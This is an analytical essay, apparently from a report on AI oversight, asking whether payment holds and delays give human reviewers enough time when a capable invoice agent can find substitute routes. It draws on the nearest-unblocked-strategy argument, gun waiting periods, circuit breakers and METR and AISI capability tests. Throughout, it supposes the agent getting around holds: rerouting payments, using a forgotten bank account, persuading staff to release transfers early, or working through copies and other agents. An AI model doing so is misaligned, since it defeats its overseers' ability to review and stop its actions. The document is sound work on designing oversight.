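Zheng and Yang's permits offer a remedy. Each permit covers one exact action, works once and expires after a set time. Just before the action takes effect, the checkpoint rechecks whether the policy has changed or somebody has withdrawn the agent's authority. A new bank account would therefore need a new permit and a new 24-hour hold. A permit for the held transfer has to remain valid for more than a day, but if it lasted a month, the agent could build up a stock of transfers that had already completed their holds. The company should also start the hold only when the request includes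 the invoice, so that reviewers have something to judge.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The company could respond by adding a rule whenever it discovers another route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this approach will keep failing for certain kinds of AI system. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the argument. If a system ranks action X as best and its designers penalise X, the system may next choose X′, the most similar action that escapes the penalty.

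The entry imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. When it plans to give people heroin, the programmers penalise that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts researching a new one. They forbid it to administer any mind-altering drug by force, so it plans to build another machine to do so, and later to pay people. After they block those routes, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of another option.

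The argument has three premises:

1. The system searches for actions that satisfy some criterion, so another action may satisfy it when the first is blocked.
2. The domain is so rich that people cannot be sure they have described all the similar actions.
3. The designers cannot state exactly what they value in that domain.

Simple games show why the last two matter. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess is too complicated for that kind of check, but its rules define winning exactly, so programmers do not need to list and prohibit every bad move.

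Arbital's evidence for the argument is that people who face a new legal restriction often switch to something that barely satisfies the letter of the law. Edwards's alleged conduct fits this pattern. Eurisko, an early computer program built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, behaved similarly when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used warships as fuel tenders so that damaged ships could quickly change places with fresh ones. After the organisers slowed the exchange, its next designs included a ship that sank itself when damaged to keep the fleet agile.

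The invoice agent satisfies the first premise, and probably the second if it can write to employees. It may satisfy the third less fully, because although the company cannot specify exactly which payments are bad, it can specify fairly exactly when money has left its account. A delay requires only a description of when money leaves, since reviewers can judge each payment while it waits. A permanent ban would require the company to identify the bad payments correctly in advance. So the argument is weaker against delays on a measurable effect than against attempts to define happiness with a list of exceptions.

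Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects in a comment on the entry that people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something subject to improvised penalties, because such a design looks doomed. He takes the argument as a reason to avoid systems with explicit, directly defined goals. Yudkowsky replies that he expects the problem to return even in systems that choose actions by predicted human approval, once somebody works out their design in more detail. They may disagree mainly about what future systems will look like. Neither answers the empirical question of how often today's agents reroute.

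Another reply is that a system could learn the purpose behind the patches. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and its owner forbids each in turn, the robot ought to infer that it shouldn't break vases. Supporters point out that learning systems often favour simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. A sensible owner would also explain the problem more generally from the start, perhaps by showing the robot a safer way to sweep.

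One objection is that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If a person gives rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the rewards come from the button, and a system that learned this might try to control the button or the person. Arbital adds that what people value has too many dimensions for a set of examples to cover.

The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company holds transfers, then the batch, and then asks employees to wait before paying by hand. The agent might infer that large payments to new accounts should wait for a person. It might equally infer that it should look for a channel with no hold, since that would have got its invoices paid sooner every time.

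Arbital recommends that designers allow only a conservative list of approved actions, rather than everything except a list of bad ones. The company would release payments to known suppliers at verified accounts immediately and hold every other payment, whatever tool the agent uses.

### How broadly to describe the outcome

That rule still has to define what counts as a payment, and some routes lead to almost the same outcome. The agent might pay 49,000 euros instead of 50,000, or sign a contract that obliges the company to pay next month.

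The company would do better to set a limit on the harm itself, such as 10,000 euros paid or promised to anyone the accounts department has not verified. Both the smaller payment and the contract would then count. Treating anything similar as equivalent would not work, because 49,000 euros is similar to 50,000, 48,000 is similar to 49,000, and continuing this way would eventually make a payment of nothing equivalent to one of 50,000.

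Merger law also has trouble with near equivalents. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses Nvidia's arrangement with Groq, a maker of AI chips. Nvidia took a nonexclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees without buying the company. It apparently made no HSR filing, and two senators suggested that the arrangement might be unlawful avoidance. The arrangement avoids the feared outcome if that outcome is a change of ownership, but it may come close if the fear is the loss of an independent competitor, depending on what Groq can still do without those employees.

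Rohit Chopra (2021), then an FTC commissioner, warned that companies can disguise a takeover as an employment agreement by undervaluing the assets and paying the rest of the price in future stock grants. He also described buyers who have the target pay its investors a special dividend first, which brings the purchase price below the threshold. For years, FTC staff had advised that such dividends could never count as avoidance, so companies could deliberately choose this route. The FTC has since withdrawn that advice.

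A description can also be too broad. If the company held every action that might eventually lead to a payment, it would hold most emails to suppliers, and the agent would be of little use. Even holding all payments could overwhelm the reviewers. If the agent pays 200 invoices a day and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take more than 33 hours of work a day. With too few reviewers, W would soon exceed 12 hours.

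Merger law limits this burden with a size threshold. The FTC accepts that a purchase that is really below the threshold needs no filing, even if the buyer chose the size to avoid review. Such a purchase may still harm competition, and the agencies can challenge it later.

The company has less chance to fix problems later, but it can use a broad description for alerts and a narrower one for holds. For example, it might flag every new contract and every change of bank details, but hold only payments and promises above 10,000 euros to unverified accounts.

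## Imperfect substitutes: evidence from delays on people and markets

Some well-known delays fail the coverage requirement and still seem to do some good. In several American states, a person who buys a handgun from a shop must wait days to collect it, but may be able to get one from a relative the same evening. If a delay with such an obvious gap saves lives, the company might reasonably ask why it should worry about its payment batch.

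Whether a delay constrains people depends on how many of them give up, how many wait and how many go elsewhere. Researchers have studied this in gun buyers, share traders and criminals, and the proportions vary widely.

### Waiting periods for handguns

A waiting period is a compulsory delay, typically two to seven days, between buying a gun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014. It compares the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. This method, difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between states and for changes that affect the whole country. It cannot fully account for other changes within a state at about the same time, such as a change in policing.

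They therefore looked separately at 1990 to 1998. In 1994 the federal Brady Act required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers and gave the authorities five days to carry them out. Nineteen states got a new waiting period only because of this law, so their legislators had not chosen it in response to local crime. The federal waiting period ended in 1998, when an instant checking system replaced it.

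Both analyses found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% over the long period and by 6% in the Brady years. The two homicide estimates match, but the one for the Brady years is less secure, because in the simplest of the three models the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, but also studied the length of the delay. They found that delays reduced firearm suicides by 2 to 5%, but found no significant effect on homicides. Their earlier draft covers 1990 to 2013 and allows each state its own long-term trend. Luca and colleagues still found a 12 to 18% fall in homicides when they allowed for such trends, so this choice does not explain the disagreement. The two teams also used different years and classified some state laws differently.

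A 2024 reanalysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, gives smaller and less certain figures. From the fifth year after a waiting period began, it estimates 2% fewer firearm suicides (95% interval from 9% fewer to 6% more) and 1% fewer firearm homicides (13% fewer to 14% more). These results are compatible with a modest benefit, but a 17% fall in homicides lies outside the interval.

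The evidence that waiting periods lead to some reduction in firearm suicides is stronger than the evidence that they reduce homicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a statistical paper that uses waiting periods as its example, cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" for the reduction in suicides.

### Did people turn to other means?

Most of these figures count firearm deaths, but the outcome that matters is deaths by any means. Counting only firearm deaths is like counting the invoice agent's bank transfers and ignoring the batch.

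Luca and colleagues found no significant change in homicides without a gun. They estimate that total homicides fell by about 12%, so if waiting periods do reduce gun homicides, switching to other methods does not appear to cancel the reduction.

Their results for suicide depend on the model. In the main model, with all the controls, suicides of every kind fell by about 2%. When they allowed for separate state trends, the fall in gun suicides shrank to between 1 and 4%, other suicides rose by about 5%, and the total did not fall. Edwards and colleagues, who also allowed for state trends, found no significant rise in other suicides, and most of their estimates in the draft pointed to a slight fall.

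Annual figures for whole states can't easily settle this. In Luca and colleagues' data, the average state had 17.3 suicides a year per 100,000 adults, 10.2 of them by gun. A 3% fall in gun suicides is therefore about 0.3 deaths per 100,000. If other means replaced every one of those deaths, non-gun suicides would rise by only about 4%. In the models with state trends, the margin of error on the estimated change in non-gun suicides is also about 4 percentage points either way. A study can therefore find "no significant substitution" even when a lot of substitution has occurred.

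Research on suicide gives a separate reason to expect incomplete substitution. Edwards and colleagues point out that suicidal crises often pass and that most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A delay that outlasts the crisis can therefore save a life even if nobody reviews the purchase.

They attribute their homicide result to the gap in the law. About 80% of criminal offenders report getting their guns through secondary or illegal markets, where no waiting period applies. Most of these people would not have used the delayed channel anyway.

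In the draft, firearm suicides fell most in states with few background checks per person, which the researchers treat as a rough sign that fewer guns are around. Where friends and neighbours own fewer guns, a buyer depends more on the shop. The researchers advise caution about this result because few states in each group changed their laws. The effect also seemed to last for a time after states repealed their delays, perhaps because buyers or sellers had not heard about the repeal. If so, some people missed the fastest legal route because they did not know it had reopened.

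Koenig and Schindler (2019), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied a six-month nationwide surge in gun demand in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states whose laws prevented immediate purchase, probably because fewer people there bought on impulse, and homicide rates were about 2% lower by comparison. This suggests that some would-be buyers lost interest.

### One exchange slows down

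On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. At the time, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automatically paused fast electronic trading in any share whose price moved too sharply, so that human traders could take in the news and match buyers with sellers. These delays, which the exchange called liquidity replenishment points, occurred a few hundred times on a normal day and lasted seconds at most.

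The same shares traded on many other venues, which had no such pauses. Federal rules allowed traders to bypass an exchange in its slow mode, and they did. In *Testimony of Larry Leibowitz*, Leibowitz (2010), chief operating officer of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that orders went to electronic markets that had few buyers and nothing to slow the fall. Procter & Gamble shares never traded below $56 on the NYSE during those twenty minutes, but elsewhere they sold for as little as $39.37. The preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC (2010), the American futures and securities regulators, puts that low at 2:47 pm, when the price was 36% below its level seven minutes earlier.

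If the goal was to delay sales of shares at absurdly low prices, the pause gained almost no time, because it applied to only one channel and sellers immediately made such sales through another.

According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, one working hypothesis in the regulators' preliminary report was that the pauses had made things worse. The article quotes the SEC's chairman as saying that the disruption "was exacerbated by disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges". A pause on the largest exchange could do this by sending sellers to venues with fewer buyers, where each sale moved the price further. The regulators cautioned in the report that it was too early for firm conclusions.

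Leibowitz disagreed. He said that the pauses had helped the market overall and certainly had not added to the problem. About 15,000 trades across all venues were later cancelled because their prices were so far out of line, and none of them had taken place on the NYSE. Of the cancelled trades, 85% were in securities listed elsewhere, so the pauses are unlikely to have caused most of the bad trades. But these figures do not show what happened to orders that went around a pause in NYSE-listed shares such as Procter & Gamble. Leibowitz conceded that most of the benefit went to orders on his own exchange, and that a single market's circuit breaker could not stop panicked trading on the others.

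If the regulators' hypothesis is right, a partial delay can do more harm than no delay, because the substitute route may do extra damage. The effective delay cannot show this harm, since a hold never makes the outcome come sooner. For example, an invoice agent that marked a whole payment batch as urgent to get one invoice out would also rush every other payment in the batch past the reviewers.

The two sides did agree on the remedy. The magazine The Trade reported that executives of the NYSE and its rival Nasdaq both told Congress that any circuit breaker for a single share must apply on every venue. Within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges had proposed one. As the SEC chairman described it, if a share in the S&P 500 index moved by more than 10% in five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes across the market. The exchange that listed the share would decide when to stop and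 restart trading, and the other venues would have to follow.

A later scheme, limit up-limit down, set price limits for individual shares on all US exchanges. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reports that the NYSE had to retire its own pauses to make way for the scheme, though it objected and still thought the pauses did some good.

### Where the trading went in 2015

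The NYSE stopped all trading from 11:32 am until 3:10 pm on 8 July 2015. There was no general crash at the same time, so the SEC could see more clearly what traders do when their usual venue is unavailable. Its staff reported their findings in *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016).

Volume did not drop during the suspension and jump afterwards, which it would have done if traders had waited for the exchange to reopen. About 87 billion dollars' worth of NYSE-listed shares changed hands that day, well within the year's normal range of 65 to 126 billion, and trading was spread over the day much as usual. Nasdaq took a large part of the business, and many smaller exchanges took some. The staff concluded that traders "simply migrated to other exchanges". They add that volume might have been even higher without the suspension, so a few traders may have stayed away.

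The study also shows roughly what it cost to switch. The spread is the gap between the best available buying and selling prices for a share. For NYSE-listed shares, the average spread rose from 0.183% to 0.269% in the minutes around the suspension. Buying 10,000 dollars' worth of shares and selling them immediately would therefore have lost a trader about 27 dollars to the spread instead of 18. The spread rose more for the smallest companies' shares, from 0.42% to 0.63%. Most traders evidently preferred paying the wider spread to waiting three and a half hours.

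### Crime that moves and crime that does not

Criminologists have long worried that locks, lighting and cameras merely move crime elsewhere, which they call displacement. But sometimes these measures also reduce crime in places they did not target, or types of crime they were not aimed at, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders do not know exactly how far the new measures extend.

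Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in 2009. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to nearby streets, to other hours or to another type of offence. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In 13 of the studies, the reviewers could compare the crime that had moved to other places with the crime prevented. Where crime did move, the amount was generally smaller than the amount prevented.

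In a later review, published in 2011, Bowers, Johnson and other colleagues looked at policing concentrated on small areas. They found 44 relevant studies, 16 of which had enough data to combine. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas and did not change significantly in surrounding areas, though the figures there also tended towards improvement.

These reviews make it hard to argue that people always find another way. But the 26% is a share of observations and does not mean that 26% of the crime moved. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement in the obvious places, so a study of burglary in neighbouring streets would record a success even if a burglar had switched to card fraud. And most of the measures make a crime harder or riskier without delaying it, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to switch than of what happens when people wait.

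### Switching costs and fading intentions

Two variables explain much of the difference between gun buyers and share traders. One is how much money, effort or risk it takes to find and switch to another route. The other is how quickly the intention fades while a person waits.

An invented case shows how they combine. A hundred employees each want to buy an expensive office chair online with a company card, but the company holds card purchases for three days. Twenty of them can't wait, so they buy the chair immediately with their own money and claim it as an expense. The other 80 find the claim form too tedious and wait. Each day, half of those still waiting lose interest, which leaves 40 after one day, 20 after two and 10 after three. The company pays for 30 chairs instead of 100, even though employees had an obvious way around the hold.

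In general, let s be the share of people who switch at once, q the share of the remaining intentions that lapse in each period, and n the number of periods. The share who still act is

s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ.

With s = 0.2, q = 0.5 and n = 3, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.3. Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

| | Buy at once by another route | Buy after the hold | Chairs bought |
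|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are tedious, interest fades | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Claims are tedious, interest lasts | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Claims take no effort, interest lasts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The company pays no claims, interest fades | 0 | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 |

If everyone's interest lasts, the hold alone prevents no purchases. It may still be useful when claims are tedious, because 80 of the purchases wait three days, which gives a manager time to review them. When claims take no effort, all 100 employees bypass the hold and the manager gets no extra time to review any purchase.

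The formula also shows when a longer hold is worthwhile. Doubling it to six days would cut the number of chairs from 30 to about 21, but no hold, however long, would bring it below 20, because 20 employees never wait. Closing the expense route would do more than doubling the hold. The same may be true of handgun waiting periods. In their draft, Edwards and colleagues found no additional effect from waits of a week or more, as one would expect if most intentions that fade do so in the first few days. They warn that the comparison depends on changes in only a few states.

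On this account, waiting periods can work where a buyer has no easy alternative and the impulse is brief. They do little to stop an offender who already gets his guns elsewhere. Share traders were far from meeting either condition. Switching exchanges cost them a fraction of a percent, and a trader who wanted to sell at noon usually still wanted to sell at one.

These successes do not contradict the coverage requirement. The requirement allows for an agent that keeps seeking the outcome and cares only about speed, and people are often less determined than that.

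### What carries over to the invoice agent

A waiting period can work without a reviewer because what the buyer wants changes as time passes. But nothing in the invoice agent's task weakens its reason for paying over time, and the late-payment penalty strengthens it. How persistent AI agents are in practice is a separate empirical question.

The agent can also switch routes easily. It can move the invoice to the batch with one more tool call, whereas an employee would have to fill in a form and perhaps explain herself. In this respect the agent is more like the traders' automatic routing than like a person looking for a gun.

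Reducing a total is also different from preventing a single event. A law that cut deaths by 3% would save many lives in a large country, even if it failed in most individual cases. If the company's hold stopped 70% of forged invoices, like the hold on chairs, each of the rest would still cost it 50,000 euros. The company might accept that rate for small payments, where it cares about the yearly loss, but for large ones it needs the time that the coverage requirement guarantees.

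An average over people may also mislead when the actors are copies of one agent. The hundred employees differ in patience and in how much they dislike forms, which is why only 20 switched. A hundred copies of the invoice agent share the same model and probably the same instructions. Their behaviour will vary from run to run, but if the instructions stress prompt payment, most may switch for the same reason. A small change to the instructions could then move s from near zero to near one, and the previous month's test would no longer be a reliable estimate of s.

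The company can try to change both variables in its favour. It could require a manager's written approval before the agent moves a held invoice to another channel, which would make switching harder. It could also cancel the payment task whenever a hold begins, so that the agent has nothing to finish until a person assigns the task again. Cancelling is the closest equivalent to a person's impulse passing, but it works only if the agent treats the task as cancelled and has no copy of the invoice in its inbox.

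## How capability adds routes and shortens them

The company worked out its holds for the agent it has today. Suppose it replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one and keeps the 24-hour holds on transfers and batches. When the old agent asked an employee to pay by hand, the payment took 30 hours because she had to find the purchase order and wait for answers to her questions. The new agent sends her every document, fills in the payment form and replies within seconds, so she pays after 8 hours.

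The new agent also finds a route, route D, that the company never listed. Years ago the company opened an account at a second bank for a branch abroad. The agent comes across the access instructions in a shared folder, writes a short program for that bank's payment system, and pays the invoice in 3 hours.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, bank transfer (24-hour hold) | hour 25 | hour 25 |
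| Route B, payment batch (24-hour hold) | hour 30 | hour 30 |
| Route C, employee pays by hand | hour 30 | hour 8 |
| Route D, account at a second bank | not found | hour 3 |
| Earliest payment | hour 25 | hour 3 |

The earliest payment has moved from hour 25 to hour 3, although the delay on every transfer and batch is unchanged. The reviewers need 12 hours, so routes C and D both fail the coverage requirement. The reviewers may have even less than 3 hours, since that figure assumes an alert at the agent's first step. A company that has forgotten an account probably doesn't monitor it, so its reviewers may first learn of the payment from a bank statement.

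### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent may make longer plans, carry out known plans more reliably, act faster, create new means of acting, or work in parallel with copies of itself and other agents. These improvements affect the company's figures in different ways.

An agent that can make longer plans has more routes available. To use route D, it has to connect a forgotten account with an unpaid invoice and then put perhaps 20 steps in the right order. An agent that looks only two or three steps ahead will see only the transfer tool and the batch.

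The agent also has to complete all those steps. The old agent might have known about the second bank and still failed because it mistyped a code or misread an error message. A more reliable agent could complete that route, so the reviewers have to account for it.

A faster agent completes its existing routes sooner, but the holds stay the same length. Even if the new agent submitted a transfer instantly, the money would still wait 24 hours. Speed is mainly a problem for routes like C, which met the requirement only because they were slow. It is also a problem for holds that the company has made as short as the requirement allows. An 11-hour hold on transfers would be just long enough if the agent's own work took an hour, but if the new agent took ten minutes, the reviewers would be 50 minutes short. A hold that lasts at least W and begins after the alert is long enough regardless of the agent's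 speed.

New means of acting, such as the program for the second bank or any flaw the agent discovers in other people's software, change the list of channels. They can also remove a delay. If the agent persuaded somebody in accounts to release held transfers early, the 24-hour delay would no longer apply to route A.

An agent that can start copies of itself may have one copy write the program while another deals with the employee, then use whichever route finishes first. It can also pass work to an agent with access it lacks, such as a purchasing agent with its own payment card.

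### Reliability over many steps

Suppose route D has 20 steps. The agent completes each one with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the attempt. The agent's chance of completing the route is p²⁰, which rises steeply as p approaches 1.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 |
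| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the relation behind the last column. When accuracy per step is near 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can manage. For example, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete plans about twice as long with the same chance of success.

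Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. The same paper finds that their accuracy per step varies over a long task, and that they may correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, always notices a failure and can retry a failed step once. If the retry is as likely to work as the first try, the agent will get through 99% of the steps, and its chance of completing route D rises from 12% to 82%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the recent growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

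Reliability also saves time. If each attempt takes an hour, whether or not it works, an agent with a 12% chance of success per attempt needs about eight hours on average to succeed, while an agent with an 82% chance needs a little over one.

Parallel copies can partly make up for poor reliability. If each copy has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with four copies and 87% with 16, provided their failures are independent. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the true gain is probably smaller. Failed attempts may also alert somebody, as when the second bank rejects a payment and telephones the company. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were already running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких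 исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

### Why the outcome never comes later

The change in the invoice example follows from a general result. Suppose a stronger agent can use every route that a weaker one can, and takes no longer on any of them. Let R be the weaker agent's set of routes and t(r) its base times, and let R′ and t′(r) be the stronger agent's. If the delays d(r) stay the same, then

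min over R′ of [t′(r) + d(r)] ≤ min over R of [t′(r) + d(r)] ≤ min over R of [t(r) + d(r)].

The first inequality is true because adding routes to a set can't raise its minimum time. The second is true because the stronger agent is at least as fast on each route. The left and right expressions are the earliest times at which the stronger and weaker agents, respectively, can bring about the outcome. The stronger agent's earliest time is therefore never later than the weaker agent's, a property called monotonicity.

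The reviewers' time follows the same pattern if the stronger agent is at least as quick between the alert and the outcome. Any time it saves before the alert makes no difference to them.

A faster agent can increase the effective delay without giving reviewers more time. Suppose the company holds only transfers, so the agent pays through the batch at hour 6. A new agent cuts the base time of a transfer from 1 hour to 6 minutes and is otherwise the same. The effective delay rises from 5 hours to 5.9 because the money could have left sooner without the hold, but it still leaves at hour 6. When a company upgrades its agent, it should therefore check the time left on each route rather than the effective delay.

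The argument depends on the stronger agent being at least as good at everything, but a newer model may not be. It might write better programs but less persuasive emails, or think for longer before each step. The company would then have to time its routes again to learn which had become faster. If the new agent can find a way around a hold, d(r) is no longer fixed, so the outcome may come sooner than the old delays suggest.

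### The fastest route and the number of routes

The number of ways an agent can get around a hold is a poor measure of how well the hold works. A hundred new routes that each take 40 hours would leave the earliest payment at hour 25, while Route D alone brings it down to hour 3.

The number of routes still matters indirectly. Suppose each new route an agent finds has a 2% chance of being too fast for the reviewers, and these chances are independent. Among 50 new routes, there is then a 64% chance that at least one is too fast. More routes also mean more work for the company, which has to check each one before it knows which are too fast.

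If the company discovers route D and puts a 24-hour hold on it, the earliest payment moves only to hour 8, when the employee pays, so route C needs another 4 hours of delay.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, using more than a hundred software tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner, so the horizon does not give t(r).

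The horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days on a new set of tasks, compared with 109 days on the old set. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier.

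She treated the 12 hours as a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the limit of the test. METR (2026) lowered recent horizons by up to 20% after correcting one modelling mistake.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve a horizon. However, the same proportional increase in task length may not always be an equally large advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems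 and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

These results are good evidence that agents can carry out longer plans more reliably, but weaker evidence about substitute routes, because METR's tasks come with a goal that a computer can check. An agent trying to get around a hold has to notice that another route exists and judge whether it will work. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Judgement seems to be improving less than programming. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

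The original tasks also leave out much of what happens in an accounts department. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR had acknowledged, including that no task involved other autonomous agents and that very few tasks penalized mistakes. The horizons are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an agent could persuade an employee to pay, or whether a failed attempt would expose the agent.

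A company that might lose 50,000 euros has to worry about any route that works half the time, and an 80% or 99% horizon would leave such routes out. This gives less force here to a common complaint about the chart, which Marcus makes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that success half the time is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. Reliability matters to someone who wants to rely on an agent's work.

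Agents seem less capable in records of real work than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for systems that run models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data to argue that benchmark trends badly overestimate what agents do in practice. He may be right about the level of ability, but success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so a company can't assume that its agent will take as long to find a route next year as it does now.

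### Breaking into a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that more closely resemble the search for a route. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. In one range, *The Last Ones*, the agent must complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI says it built the range because tests of single skills do not show whether a model can chain dozens of steps together.

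A later range, *Zero Energy*, has stronger defences and no route that the designers deliberately put there. The results for both ranges are:

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 |
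| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The averages on *The Last Ones* show how much the final steps matter. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. If every step were equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would take a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would take about 98.4%. The improvement AISI found between the two versions of Mythos Preview would therefore need a gain of only about two percentage points per step. With ten runs each, luck could also explain some or all of the difference.

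Models can rank differently on different tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on expert tasks that test narrow skills (71.4% against 68.6%), but at first completed the 32-step attack less often. Neither model is at least as good as the other at everything, so the monotonicity argument does not apply to this pair.

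*Zero Energy* is the best evidence that a more capable agent can find routes its overseers have not counted. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with an expert-reviewed security design, where the agents had to obtain the password data of an administrator in the research department. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the agents only that objective, and that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

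The designers had also misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. The result is less impressive as hacking because the agents started closer to their goal than AISI intended, but the router also gave them another route, as the second bank account does for the company.

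GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, but the newer model's fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. If reviewers needed 12 hours and received an alert at the start, they could have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra's median run but not its fastest. A company that chooses a hold based on a single timed run or an average may badly overestimate how long its reviewers have.

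AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for the test, and the network had automated protection but no security staff or real users. The test therefore does not show that an agent could persuade a person or escape a team that was looking for it. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team".

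Another set of tests, on software in real use, supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave models an objective but no planted flaw or set path. On the easy challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 14%.

### Faster defenders

Monotonicity depends on the company changing nothing, but defenders can use better AI too. An AI reviewer that compared bank details and traced the supplier might cut W from 12 hours to 2. Even route D would then leave enough time, if it had an alert. The company could also extend a hold or close the second account. Part of W is harder to shorten, because the company still has to wait for the supplier to answer the phone, and a decision that requires a person may have to wait until that person is awake.

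Before the upgrade, the company could also give the new model a copy of its payment systems and ask it to find ways to pay the invoice. This search need not be expensive. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on *Zero Energy* cost 168 dollars, although The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI spent five months building and preparing the range. The search could find route D, but the company still couldn't be sure that there is no route E.

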